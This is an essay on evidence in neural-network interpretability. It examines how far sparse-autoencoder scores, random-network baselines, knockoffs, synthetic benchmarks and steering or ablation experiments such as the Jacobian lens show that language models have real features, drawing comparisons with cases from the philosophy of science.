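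For each autoencoder, they sampled 100 latents (its units, each with a direction and a coefficient). A separate language model read texts in which a latent's coefficient was high and wrote a description of what those texts had in common. It then received texts with some tokens marked and used the description to judge whether the coefficient was above zero at those tokens. The score is the probability that the model ranks a correctly marked text above an incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

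For the largest model, the trained and random versions scored about the same, while the noise version scored near chance. The autoencoders also reconstructed the random versions' activations about as well as the trained version's. In the smallest models the random versions scored relatively low, which agrees with earlier work on single-layer transformers, but the gap between trained and random versions narrowed as the models grew.

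The paper first appeared in January 2025 as *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers* and has since become more cautious. The later version reports similar scores for random and trained networks "in many settings". Heap and colleagues claim that average scores like these are not enough to show that autoencoders find something extra in trained networks, but they do not claim that autoencoders find nothing extra.

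Even the cautious version weakens the usual argument for features. That argument's first premise, that reconstruction is accurate and people can describe the coefficients, is also true of networks with random weights, so it provides little evidence about what training produced.

A random network can probably pass this test because its input is still text. Suppose each embedding is already a sum *x* = *Dz* of a few directions from a large set *D*, which is the structure autoencoders are designed to find. Multiplying *x* by a layer's random weights *W* gives *WDz*, a sum with the same few coefficients along different directions. Heap and colleagues also fed random noise, which has no such structure, into small random networks, and the outputs still looked fairly sparse. Random layers may therefore preserve sparse structure, create it, or both, and Heap and colleagues do not settle which.

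The latents themselves did differ. Those in the random networks tended to respond to one word or fragment, such as "small", "tasks" or "papers", whereas one latent in the trained 6.9-billion-weight model responded to both "Development" and "Authority" in texts about economic development. Heap and colleagues measured the difference by computing the entropy of each latent's activity over tokens, which is zero when all the activity is on one token and higher when it is spread over many. This entropy rose from layer to layer in the trained networks but stayed low in the random ones. Only the trained networks had latents that responded to many tokens and still matched their descriptions well.

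This is better evidence than the average score, and a doubter can accept it. Training made some coefficients respond to different words that have something in common. Entropy alone is a crude measure, since a latent that responded to forty unrelated words would also have high entropy. And a network that groups words by meaning doesn't have to treat each group as a separate unit.

### Random directions in the autoencoder

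Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) randomized part of the autoencoder instead of the network in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, using the language models Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B. In one version, they fixed the dictionary's directions at random values and trained the rest. In another, they fixed the weights that compute the coefficients at random values and trained only the thresholds and the directions. In a third, they let training move each direction at most about 37 degrees from its random starting point.

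If the usual scores measure how well training has found a network's features, a fully trained autoencoder should score much higher than these. The table gives the main comparison.

| What the score measures | Fully trained | Partly random |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the activations' variation that the autoencoder rebuilds | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| How well descriptions predict the coefficients | 0.90 | 0.87 |
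| How well single latents pick out named properties, such as sentiment | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| How precisely one can edit the model by changing latents | 0.72 | 0.73 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that such scores cannot certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. That seems right, though none of their versions is fully random. Even when the directions are fixed, training still determines which inputs each latent responds to. A direction 37 degrees from its starting point has a cosine of 0.8 with it, which leaves a perpendicular component of 0.6 that training could set freely, and 2,304 dimensions allow a lot of freedom. The results therefore don't show that fully trained autoencoders learn nothing. But if a score barely falls when training has much less control over the dictionary, that score is weak evidence that the dictionary is correct.

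The high scores for descriptions also fit one of the rival explanations, that a trained network simply places similar texts near each other. If it does, the texts furthest along almost any direction will have something in common, which a language model can often describe.

### The dead salmon

In 2009 neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. In a standard analysis of the time, activity in parts of its brain appeared to predict the emotions in the photographs. A scan divides the brain into many thousands of small regions, and the analysis did not correct for testing so many. If each of 50,000 regions has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing a test by luck, about 50 will pass.

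In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues (2025) argue that research on neural networks has the same problem. They gave BERT, a language model, random weights and ran 300 film reviews through it. Several components of its activations correlated with whether a review was positive, and a simple classifier trained on the activations predicted this better than chance.

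They first propose treating random weights as a null hypothesis, the explanation a researcher must rule out before claiming a discovery. The researcher applies the same method to the same architecture with random weights and checks whether the trained network gives a clearly different result. In the simplest version, the researcher might repeat the analysis on 99 random networks. If the trained network were no different from them, it would have only a 1 in 100 chance of scoring highest. Méloux and colleagues report that their version of the test removed some false discoveries by classifiers of this kind and made the remaining effects considerably smaller.

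Comparing a random network to the salmon is slightly misleading. No information about the photographs reached the salmon's brain, so every finding was false. The words of a review do reach a random network, so a classifier that detects "terrible" in its activations has found something real, though the network didn't learn it. The closest match to the salmon is Heap and colleagues' noise version, where the words never reached the network and the descriptions failed, as they should.

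Méloux and colleagues call the random baseline "a very low bar". They think the deeper problem is that several incompatible explanations can fit the same activations equally well, just as Spearman's one cause and Thomson's many causes fit the same test scores. If two explanations both beat the baseline, comparing them with random networks cannot show which is correct.

### Knockoffs and false discoveries

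An autoencoder with 32,768 latents offers plenty of opportunity for lucky correlations. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, limits them with knockoffs, which are artificial copies of the variables under test. The method worked as follows:

1. Enkhbayar took an autoencoder for the smallest Pythia model and kept the 512 latents with the highest average coefficients on 4,096 sentences from film reviews.
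2. For each latent he generated a knockoff with nearly the same pattern of correlations with the other latents, without using the information about which reviews were positive.
3. He trained one classifier to predict whether a review was positive from all 1,024 variables.
4. For each latent he computed *W*, the size of the classifier's weight on the latent minus the size of its weight on the knockoff.

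If a latent adds no information about sentiment, its knockoff is just as likely to receive the larger weight, so *W* is as likely to be negative as positive. The number of strongly negative values therefore indicates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to luck. Enkhbayar chose the smallest threshold *t* for which

(1 + number of latents with *W* ≤ −*t*) / (number of latents with *W* ≥ *t*) ≤ 0.1

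The threshold was 0.158, and 129 latents reached it. At most 11 can have fallen below −0.158, since 12/129 is 0.093 but 13/129 is more than 0.1.

The knockoff method guarantees only that the share of false positives would average at most 10% over many repetitions, provided the knockoffs imitate the latents well. This is weaker than Enkhbayar's claim that at most 10% of the 129 selected latents are false positives. He generated the knockoffs from a normal distribution, but sparse coefficients are often exactly zero. One of his ten strongest latents was above zero for only 5% of the sentences. The other 383 latents, which he describes as noise or spurious correlations, may respond to something other than sentiment, such as the names of actors.

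Even a perfect version of the test would show only that a coefficient carries information about sentiment that the other latents do not, so a latent in a random network that responded to "terrible" could correctly pass. Knockoffs guard against chance results, but finding out what training contributed still requires a comparison with random networks.

### Labels and new inputs

Researchers usually label a latent by looking at the inputs for which its coefficient is highest. The label is written to fit these inputs, so they cannot also confirm it. It may also summarize them poorly. For one latent in a random network, Heap and colleagues list three top texts, which mention Starkville, a company called Stark Raving Solutions and Tony Stark. The language model's label was about people or entities that have authority over something. A few new sentences about judges and landlords would probably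 have refuted it.

In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) tested latents on new inputs without using a label. They collected 15 short texts that activated a latent and asked a language model to write ten more like them. The latent's sensitivity is the fraction of the new texts that give it a coefficient above zero.

They tried this on an autoencoder with about a million latents, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Most of the latents they tested did well. But of the 1,347 that had scored at least 0.9 for interpretability, 82 responded to no more than half of the new texts, and 23 of those to no more than a fifth. A latent labelled "harmful requests" could therefore score very well for interpretability and still miss most harmful requests.

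To check whether the language model had written poor imitations, Tian and colleagues showed people 62 of the new texts that had failed to activate a latent, without telling them which texts had failed. People rated 79% of these "indistinguishable" from the originals, close to the 83% for texts that had activated the latent.

A rate of 82 in 1,347 is only about 6%, but Tian and colleagues could test only 2,061 of the 10,000 latents they sampled, because the rest responded too rarely or stopped responding when the texts were shortened. They warn that this selection may favour simpler latents. Across seven designs, they also found that larger autoencoders had lower average sensitivity.

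In neutral terms, some coefficients stay at zero for texts that people cannot tell apart from those that activate them. Someone who believes in features can say that the autoencoder has captured a real feature badly, or that the network's feature is narrower than people noticed, while a doubter can say that the coefficient never corresponded to anything that functions as a unit in the network. The result is compatible with either view, but it shows that the label misdescribes the coefficient.

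### Data with known features

Checking whether an autoencoder recovers the right features requires knowing what they are, which is possible with artificial data. Heap and colleagues repeated an earlier experiment in which each artificial activation was a sum of about five features from a set of 512, in a space of 256 dimensions. The autoencoder recovered the features almost perfectly, but only if the sparsity penalty was within a certain range. Researchers can find this range for artificial data by trying different penalties and comparing the recovered features with the true ones, but they can't do this for a language model because its true features are unknown.

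Korznikov and colleagues made the task harder and, they argue, more realistic. They used 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions as the features, and made each activation by adding up about 20 of them with varying coefficients. Every feature was equally common in one experiment, while feature frequencies ranged from about 1 in 16 to 1 in 300,000 in the other. The table shows how many features each of four autoencoder designs recovered.

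| Design | Equally common features | Unequally common features |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka | Almost none | 7 to 9% |

BatchTopK, for example, recovered only 3 of the 3,200 equally common features. Yet the three designs that failed accounted for about 67% of the variation in the activations, which researchers would normally consider fairly good.

A rough calculation shows why rebuilding activations is so much easier than finding the features. Take a dictionary of 3,200 directions that has nothing to do with the true ones. For any activation, the closest direction in it will typically be about 70 degrees away, and using it removes some 12% of the activation's squared length. Doing this 20 times leaves 0.88²⁰ of it, or about 8%. A patient search could therefore account for roughly nine tenths of the variation with entirely wrong directions. (An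 autoencoder does worse because it computes all its coefficients in one step.)

TopK recovered nearly all the directions when the features were equally common, so the data were not the only reason that the other designs failed. But 100 dimensions is at best borderline for this task. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) explain in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that the width the best methods need to read back sparse features grows in proportion to the number of features present at once, multiplied by a logarithmic factor. For 20 features out of 3,200, that is about 20 × ln(160), or 101, before allowing for an unknown constant.

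When the frequencies were unequal, all four designs found mainly the most common features. This failure is easier to excuse, because a feature that occurs once in 300,000 inputs contributes very little to the total error. It is still a serious limitation for anyone who wants a complete list of features or is looking for something the network does rarely.

It is hard to say how much of this applies to language models. Collins raised the same problem about the artificial pulses that Weber's critics used for calibration. In a test on data with known contents, a failure is more informative than a success. Korznikov and colleagues built their data to match the assumptions of a sparse autoencoder exactly, and set the autoencoder's size and sparsity to the true values. If a design fails under these conditions, we need a special reason to trust it on a real network. A success carries over to a real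 network only if that network has features of the assumed kind.

In *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025) estimate how many features a network represents from how evenly the sum of an autoencoder's coefficients is divided among its latents. In toy models, where the number of features is known, their estimate had a correlation of 0.94 with the true number. They then applied the method to the smallest Pythia model, where the number is unknown. The toy-model result is a reason to try the method, but the estimate for Pythia is a count of features only if Pythia's features resemble those of the toy models.

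Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained autoencoders on points around a circle, a single two-dimensional feature, and found that the autoencoders used extra latents to cover it in smaller and smaller arcs. In a simulation where the most common feature had a continuous shape like this, an autoencoder with 100 million latents found only 3 million features, because most of the latents went to that one shape. When the points also varied in their distance from the centre, extra latents soon stopped helping, and the shape did not take up most of the latents. Michaud and colleagues do not know which case is closer to real networks, so the number of latents is an unreliable guide to the number of features.

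### Splitting, absorption and the theory of atomic features

The size of a dictionary also affects which features it seems to contain. A small one may have a single latent for words that begin with "a", while a larger one has separate latents for "ab", "ap" and "as". Researchers call this feature splitting. In a related failure called absorption, a latent for mathematics stays at zero for texts about algebra because a more specific latent activates instead. Optimising for sparsity makes both more likely, just as it favoured a separate direction for red squares.

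This looks bad for the claim that a network has a definite list of features. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) try to defend that claim in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They assume that every activation is exactly a sum of at most *K* directions from a fixed set of *M*, which they call atoms, and that the inputs are varied enough to explore every combination of *K* atoms. They prove that no other dictionary can rebuild all the activations exactly using fewer than *K* directions per input, and that any dictionary with fewer than *M* directions that rebuilds them exactly must sometimes use at least 2*K* directions for an input.

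Real dictionaries are smaller than *M* and only approximate, so the more useful result concerns those. Let *p*<sub>*i*</sub> be the probability that atom *i* is present in an input, and let *T*(*m*) be the total of these probabilities for all atoms rarer than the *m*-th commonest. A good dictionary of size *m* will contain atom *i* if *p*<sub>*i*</sub> ≥ *C* × *T*(*m*), where *C* is a constant. Larger dictionaries should therefore contain more of the atoms, starting with the commonest. Peng and colleagues derive three predictions:

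- Many directions in a small dictionary will reappear in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts will share many directions.
- Sufficiently large dictionaries will have latents for both general and specific properties, such as "music" and "jazz".

The tests used two models that turn texts into lists of numbers for search and comparison, one from Google and one from Nvidia, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match within about 46 degrees in each of the five larger dictionaries. Dictionaries trained on different collections of texts shared 26% to 59% of their directions.

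A doubter can check both results, because they concern only dictionaries and the angles between directions. Chance cannot explain the matches either, because two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions are almost always within a few degrees of a right angle.

It is less clear whether the first two results favour atoms over other explanations, partly because "many" is vague. Suppose the probability of an atom falls with the square of its rank. Then *T*(4,096) is roughly proportional to 1/4,096, and even if *C* is as low as 1, the theorem guarantees recovery of only about the 64 most common atoms. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that the guarantee is weak, and autoencoders recovered far more in their simulations. But the theorem did not predict 70%, and it would also have been compatible with 10%.

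Comparisons with other methods are more informative. Principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, usually gave no matches between collections and never more than 15%. When Peng and colleagues grouped the texts into more clusters, all the clusters became smaller, whereas larger dictionaries kept about as many general latents as small ones and added specific ones. This is evidence against the simplest version of the idea that latents only mark clusters of similar texts, but they could still mark overlapping clusters, in which a text can belong to both "French" and "recipe".

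The test of the third prediction can be described without assuming features, although the prediction itself sounds as if it assumes them. Peng and colleagues took texts with known properties, such as the first letters of a word, the location of a city or the classification of a species, and measured how well the best single latent matched each property. On average, the match was best in the two largest dictionaries at every level of generality. The table shows the latent that best matched words beginning with "a" in each of three Google dictionaries. Each number is the share of words with a given beginning for which that latent was above zero.

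| Size of dictionary | ah | ab | ap | as |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 1.00 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.99 |
| 2,048 | 1.00 | 0.24 | 0.34 | 0.39 |
| 131,072 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.98 |

The general latent broke up in the middle dictionary and returned in the largest. This was a riskier prediction than the other two, since most researchers expected larger dictionaries to keep splitting features. However, the dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller dictionaries use as many latents per input as the largest. They suggest that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few latents per input. Their theory fits this result too, so it could have accommodated either outcome. A researcher's choice of how many latents to allow can also decide whether there seems to be a feature for "a".

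Their explanation of the middle row does presuppose atoms. They describe its latents as "molecules", mixtures of directions such as one for "a" and others for "ab", and they get those ingredients by treating the largest dictionary as a list of atoms. A doubter can accept that the smaller dictionary's directions are roughly sums of the larger one's, but this doesn't show that the larger dictionary is the fundamental one.

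### Repeated runs and shared assumptions

Training an autoencoder starts from random values, so researchers can repeat it with different starting values and compare the resulting dictionaries of features. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported that autoencoders trained on the same data from different starting values learn different features. Even if two such dictionaries rebuild the activations equally well, they cannot both be the complete list of the network's features.

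Peng and colleagues' theory offers a solution, because both dictionaries could contain the most common atoms and differ in the rest. The directions that recur would then be the trustworthy ones. It is sensible to choose directions to study this way, but directions can recur for other reasons. Korznikov and colleagues found that directions often stay close to their random starting points during training, so two runs with the same starting points may match for that reason alone. Overlap between dictionaries trained on different texts is therefore convincing only if they started from different random directions.

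Runs with different starting points still share the same assumptions. Suppose two dictionaries are 90% likely to match well if the network has separate features, and 60% likely to match if it does not, because the texts and the sparsity penalty push both runs towards the same solution. A match then multiplies the odds in favour of features by 1.5. Ten matches would not multiply the odds by 1.5 to the tenth power, or about 58, because whatever made the first pair match without features would make the others match too. Using ten autoencoder designs instead of ten runs of one design would help a little, but nearly all designs assume that activations are sums of a few directions. The agreement between Perrin's values of Avogadro's number was more impressive because the calculations from droplets, helium and the blue of the sky had so little in common.

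Agreement between two networks is a step towards that kind of independence. When Peng and colleagues compared the largest dictionaries for the Google and Nvidia models, about 11,000 of the 131,072 latents in each had a counterpart in the other whose coefficient had a correlation of at least 0.7 with theirs. The shared latents include ones for mechanical bearings, trade tariffs and comments in computer code. Since separate companies trained the two networks, a quirk of one network cannot explain these matches.

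But the texts might explain this agreement, since both networks processed texts about tariffs. Heap and colleagues' random networks had latents for single words, and if two random networks each had a latent for "tariffs", those latents would match too. A fair test would therefore include a pair of random networks and count only the matches that the trained pair has beyond those in the random pair.

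## Evidence from intervention: from electrons to features

Matching latents in two networks do not show that either network uses what the latents respond to. Researchers can test this by changing an internal quantity and recording the effect on the output. Since the 1980s, several philosophers of science have argued that interventions of this kind give better reason to believe in unobserved entities than explanations do.

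### Electrons as tools

The best-known argument is Ian Hacking's, from 1983. Like Morpurgo, physicists at Stanford were looking for free quarks. They measured the charge on a small superconducting ball, and one of them told Hacking that when they needed to change the charge, they sprayed the ball with electrons or positrons, which are like electrons but positively charged. Hacking concluded that "if you can spray them, then they are real."

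His claim was about things that experimenters use as tools for investigating something else. He did not mean that experimenting on something shows that it exists, since the physicists experimenting on quarks might have found none. His main example was a Stanford electron gun called PEGGY II. Physicists shone polarised laser light on a crystal, which emitted electrons that mostly spun one way, and reversing the polarisation reversed the spin. They fired the electrons at a target and found that the scattering rates for the two spins differed by about one part in 10,000. From this they learned something about the weak nuclear force, which they understood far less well than electrons.

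A doubter could object that "we sprayed positrons" presupposes positrons, just as "an electron left this track" presupposes electrons. The doubter would accept only that the physicists held a certain radioactive source near the ball, and that the ball then behaved in an electric field as if its positive charge had increased. These observations support the claim that something carrying positive charge reached the ball, but they provide little evidence about what it was.

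The best reply on Hacking's behalf is to restate the rest of the evidence in the same way. Physicists reversed the polarisation of a laser at one end of a three-kilometre accelerator, and the scattering at the other end changed slightly, in step with the laser. They had built the apparatus because they thought such a change was possible. Someone who doubted that electrons exist would have had no reason to expect it. This is strong evidence, but concluding that electrons exist still requires an inference from neutrally described results to their best explanation. Intervening therefore improves the neutral evidence but does not remove the circle. The evidence is better because the physicists decided when to reverse the polarisation, which makes it hard to argue that some other event caused both the reversals and the changes in scattering.

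Critics have called Hacking's standard both too strict and too lax. Nobody can use black holes to manipulate other things, yet there is good evidence that black holes exist. Engineers routinely inject "holes" into semiconductors, where a hole is a place without an electron that moves like a positive charge. Holes are useful tools, but many physicists would hesitate to count them as particles alongside electrons. A successful intervention can show that a description picks out something that has effects, without showing that this thing is a basic unit.

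### Causes without theories

Nancy Cartwright, also writing in 1983, argued for believing in causes but not in the theories that describe them. When the leaves of her lemon tree turned yellow, she suspected that water had collected at the bottom of its barrel. She drilled a hole, and foul water ran out. Water could not have made the tree ill if there had been none, so anyone who accepts a causal explanation must also accept that the cause exists. She argued that theoretical laws are different because physicists often treat one phenomenon with several incompatible sets of equations and use whichever is convenient. The equations cannot all be true, so their usefulness is a poor reason to believe any of them.

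This is why a person cannot accept the explanation and deny that the water exists. But a doubter need not accept the explanation, and would be persuaded instead by the drilling, which might have produced no water.

In *Justifying scientific beliefs*, Ghins rejects inference to the best explanation altogether. He discusses van Fraassen's example of a house with grey hair on the floor, disappearing cheese and small noises. People rightly infer a mouse, but in his view they are right because they have learned from experience that grey-haired, cheese-eating animals cause such traces and that mice are such animals, not because a mouse explains the traces well.

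He sets four conditions for believing in a property that nobody can perceive directly:

- people must have observed it, at least indirectly;
- experience must have established a causal link between it and something they can perceive;
- independent methods of detecting it must agree;
- if it has a numerical value, they must have measured it with instruments already known to be reliable.

The mouse argument starts from a neutral description, since anyone can agree about the hair and cheese. The argument is harder to make for electrons, because nobody has watched an electron make a track. Ghins replies that charge is observable in large bodies, for example when the leaves of an electroscope repel each other, and that a very small charge is the same property in a smaller amount. He remains agnostic about properties that resemble nothing people can perceive, including spin. On his view, the physicists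 who used PEGGY II had good reason to believe in the charge of their electrons but not in the spin they were reversing. This result is uncomfortable, though he could point out that a neutral report of the experiment mentions only the laser and the scattering.

His other example is Neptune, which astronomers inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. He thinks they had strong grounds for believing in it before anyone saw it, because experience had confirmed Newton's laws. But Urbain Le Verrier used similar reasoning to infer a planet called Vulcan from irregularities in the orbit of Mercury, and Vulcan does not exist. A causal law can fail in a new case, so past experience does not remove the need to compare rival explanations.

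John Wright (not the Wright who gave the football match example) offers another argument that doesn't appeal to explanation, adapting an image from the physicist Arthur Eddington. Suppose a net with two-inch holes brings up fish of many sizes, all longer than two inches. The smallest fish in the sea might be 2 inches long, or 1.9, or 1.8, and it would be a coincidence if the limit fell exactly at the size of the holes. So there are probably smaller fish. Our eyes also miss anything below a certain size, and it would be a similar coincidence if the smallest things in the world were just large enough to see.

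This argument accounts for selection correctly because it doesn't treat the absence of small fish from the catch as evidence that there are none. It makes it likely that some things are too small to see, but not that any of them are electrons.

### Sodium in a squid's nerve

Intervention works especially well when experimenters can control the supposed cause without relying on the claim they are testing. Aizawa (2026), in *A Material Theory of Abduction*, examines such a case. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley argued that sodium ions, which are positively charged sodium atoms, rush into a nerve fibre at the start of a nerve impulse. They used a squid's giant nerve fibre, which is about half a millimetre thick, and proceeded as follows:

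1. They inserted fine electrodes, which let them set the voltage across the fibre's membrane and measure the current through it.
2. With the fibre in sea water, they lowered the voltage by 65 millivolts. A current flowed inwards for a moment.
3. They replaced the sea water with a solution that contained choline instead of sodium, and lowered the voltage again. The early inward current was gone, and a small outward current flowed instead.
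4. They put the sea water back. Most of the inward current returned.

The early inward current disappeared in the choline solution and largely returned in sea water. Reporting this as "removing the sodium stopped the sodium current" would presuppose the conclusion. The sodium hypothesis explains all three results. Ions tend to move from high to low concentration, so sodium should enter the fibre from sea water and leave it when there is none outside.

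If the choline solution had simply damaged the fibre, the current should not have returned in step 4. It did return, though not completely, probably because the fibre deteriorated during the changes of solution. Damage would also not obviously explain why the current reversed in step 3 instead of just stopping.

Aizawa denies that Hodgkin and Huxley made an inference to the best explanation, since they did not list rival explanations and reject them. He holds that because an influx of sodium explains the current, there is some reason to believe the influx occurred, but that the case became convincing only after many experiments. He connects explanation with truth by asking how an influx could explain the current if there was no influx.

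This is correct if "explains" means that the sodium produced the current. But then "sodium explains the current" is a presupposing description, which a doubter will reject, accepting only that sodium *would* explain the current if it entered. The support then comes from the pattern across the three solutions and from the failure of rival explanations such as damage.

Nobody doubted that sodium exists, and Hodgkin and Huxley controlled the amount outside the fibre by mixing the solution themselves, so they had to infer only what it did. Researchers who study features usually have to infer both that a feature exists and what it does.

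### Adding and removing directions

Researchers who study networks can set any activation to any value. Adding a direction to an activation is called steering. If *h* is the activation and *v* is a direction of length 1, the new activation is

*h* + *αv*

where *α* is a number the researcher chooses. Removing a direction is called ablation. The researcher measures how far the activation extends along *v* and subtracts that much:

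*h* − (*h* · *v*)*v*

For example, suppose a layer has two neurons, its activation is (2, 1), and the direction is (0.6, 0.8). The activation's component along this direction is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2. Steering with *α* = 3 changes the activation to (3.8, 3.4), and ablation changes it to (0.8, −0.6). The later layers then run as usual on the changed activation.

Everyone can agree on what the researcher added and what came out. As with the positrons, the problem is the name.

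| Presupposing description | Neutral description |
|---|---|
| We sprayed the ball with positrons. | We held this source near the ball, and its positive charge appeared to increase. |
| Removing the sodium stopped the sodium current. | The early inward current disappeared in the choline solution and largely returned in sea water. |
| We activated the deception feature, and the model lied. | We added this vector at this layer, and more of the answers were false. |
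| We removed the model's awareness of being tested. | We subtracted this vector's contribution, and the model behaved worse. |

The result, as described neutrally in the third row, shows that the vector affects the answers. It does not show that the network uses the same direction when it gives a false answer and no one intervenes, and at least three other things could produce the effect.

One alternative explanation is a correlated direction. Stories contain a lot of lying, so a direction labelled "deception" may overlap with one for fiction. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.4, adding 10 units of the first also adds 4 units along the second. The false answers might then come from the model treating the question as part of a story.

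Another is that a large enough *α* produces an activation unlike any that the network computes from text. The network's behaviour may then be poor evidence of how it normally operates. Adding random vectors of the same length is a useful control, because it shows how much of the effect any change of that size would produce.

Finally, the vector may directly favour certain output words. A network's last step turns the final activation into a score for every word, so each word has a direction that raises its score. Adding the direction for "no" will make a model deny things, whether or not it had previously represented a denial. Comparing the vector with random ones does not rule this out, because few random vectors favour any particular word.

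### Descriptions of inputs and effects on outputs

A label based on the texts that activate a latent may be a poor guide to the effect of adding the latent's direction. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, trained 90 sparse autoencoders on three language models and gave each autoencoder an interpretability score and a steering score. The interpretability score came from a language model's descriptions of latents, much as in the tests on random networks. To measure steering, they added a latent's direction while the model answered ordinary requests. A language model then rated whether the answers showed the intended concept, followed the request and read fluently. The steering score combines these ratings so that any very low rating pulls the whole score down.

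The two scores had a rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of about 0.30, which means that in a random pair of the autoencoders, the more interpretable one also steers better about 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest autoencoders and roughly zero or negative among the least sparse.

Wang and colleagues then selected latents by how much amplifying them changed the model's confidence about the next word. This improved steering by about 53% over the best earlier selection method. After this selection, interpretability no longer predicted success, though success here meant how much each autoencoder's steering improved, and an autoencoder that already steered well had less room to improve. Even so, if interpretable latents were the units with which the network computes, one would expect a stronger connection than 0.30. The results fit better with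 the view that descriptions of a latent's inputs and of its effects are separate claims that each need their own evidence.

### Exchanging a spider for an ant

A researcher can avoid this mismatch by choosing directions by their effects from the start. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, did this at Anthropic with the company's Claude models. For each layer, they measured how a small change in the activation affects the final activation, and averaged this over a thousand texts and all later positions in each text. Combining the average with the network's last step gives one direction for every word in the model's vocabulary. A small push in that direction tends to raise the word's score, immediately or later. They call the method the Jacobian lens, after the table of derivatives it averages.

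The researchers can use the lens to read an activation by listing the words whose directions are strongest in it. They can also use it to swap two words, such as "spider" and "ant". They calculate how much of each word's direction the activation contains, swap the two amounts, and leave the rest of the activation unchanged.

In one test, the model had to think of a sport and name it. It answered "Soccer", but when the direction for soccer was swapped with the one for rugby, it answered "Rugby". This is weak evidence that the model had been thinking of soccer, because the directions are defined by their effect on which words the model produces. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that their method makes some effect of this kind likely.

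A better test used the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is". The model's answer was "8". "Spider" appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer, but it ranked high in the lens at the middle layers. When the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant", the answer became "6". A direction that only made the model more likely to output "ant" would not have changed the answer to "6". As in Hacking's use of electrons, the intervention had a predictable effect on something else.

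The table gives the success rates for both kinds of test. To test whether the lens directions were special, the researchers also obtained a vector for each concept without using the lens. They split each vector into a part that a few lens directions could express and a remainder.

| What the researchers exchanged | Named item changed as intended | Answer to a two-step question changed as intended |
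|---|---|---|
| Lens directions | 88% | 60% |
| Part of the separate vector that lens directions express | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder of that vector | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant lens amounts held at their original values | 0% | 6% |

(For named items, success means that the new item was among the five likeliest words. For two-step questions, the new answer had to be the likeliest. In a separate set of 50 two-step questions, exchanging lens directions succeeded 70% of the time in two models and 54% in a smaller one.)

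The remainder made up most of the vector but had much less effect, so the part that the lens directions express seems to matter most for these tasks. The comparison somewhat favours the lens, because the researchers selected its directions for their average influence on outputs. The last row is also ambiguous. Holding the lens amounts at their original values may have blocked the route by which the remainder worked, as the researchers conclude, but it may also have kept pushing the model towards its original answer.

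They also considered a more specific rival explanation, that the direction for "ant" already contains some of the direction for "6". If so, swapping the animals should take effect at the same depth in the network as swapping the numbers. The animal swap took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that later layers computed the number of legs from the animal.

Another experiment shows that reading a word from an activation is not enough to establish that the model is using it for a given task. The researchers gave the model a passage in Spanish and exchanged "Spanish" for "French" in the lens. When asked to name a famous author in the passage's language, the model switched from García Márquez to Victor Hugo, but when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote in Spanish. "Spanish" ranked high in the lens in both cases, but only the first task depended on it. A researcher who inferred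 from the word's presence that the model was using the idea "Spanish" to continue the passage would have been wrong, at least about the part of the activation that the lens identifies.

The researchers also removed the ten most active lens directions at each position across a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to output. Over the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero, while the model judged the sentiment of a text about as well as before. One control removed ten random directions instead, but this may be a much milder change because a random direction usually accounts for very little of an activation. When the researchers studied how the model describes its own experience, they used controls that changed the activations by the same amount. Removing the lens directions made these descriptions flat and mechanical, while the controls had little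 effect. Removing the lens directions also flattened the model's descriptions of other people's experience, so it would be wrong to describe the result as removing the model's access to its own experience.

The paper's title compares these directions to a global workspace, a proposed system in the brain that makes a small amount of information available for speech and reasoning. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026), two neuroscientists who helped develop that theory, call the result a "discovery". Their commentary was not entirely independent of the research, because Anthropic was still revising its report, partly in response to their questions. Exchanging or removing certain directions in the middle layers changes the network's answers to questions that require an unstated step, and has much less effect on several simpler tasks. This is substantial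 evidence that the network uses something along these directions. It doesn't settle whether the directions are the network's basic units or a convenient way to describe and manipulate something more complicated, as holes are in a semiconductor.

### Tests that any network can pass

Researchers sometimes want to show that a network carries out a particular algorithm, which is a stronger claim than that a direction has an effect. *Causal Abstraction* (2023) sets out the usual standard, which is that the network and the algorithm should respond in the same way to corresponding changes.

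The text "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to" should continue with "Juana". An algorithm could record whether the giver is the person named first or second, and then output the other name. Changing that record from "second" to "first" would make the algorithm output "Kristi". To test whether a network works this way, researchers run it on another text in which the person named first is the giver. They copy the part of the activation that supposedly holds the record into the run on the mango text, and check whether the network now outputs "Kristi".

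They first have to decide which part of the activation holds the record. They do this with a map that translates activations into new coordinates and back again, and they train the map to make the test succeed. Usually they allow only linear maps, which for this purpose just rotate the axes. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the map can be any reversible function. They proved that every algorithm for the task then matches every network that performs it, given some fairly mild assumptions:

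- the possible inputs can be listed, as texts can;
- different inputs always produce different activations;
- at every layer, some activation leads to each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to match the algorithm's steps in order.

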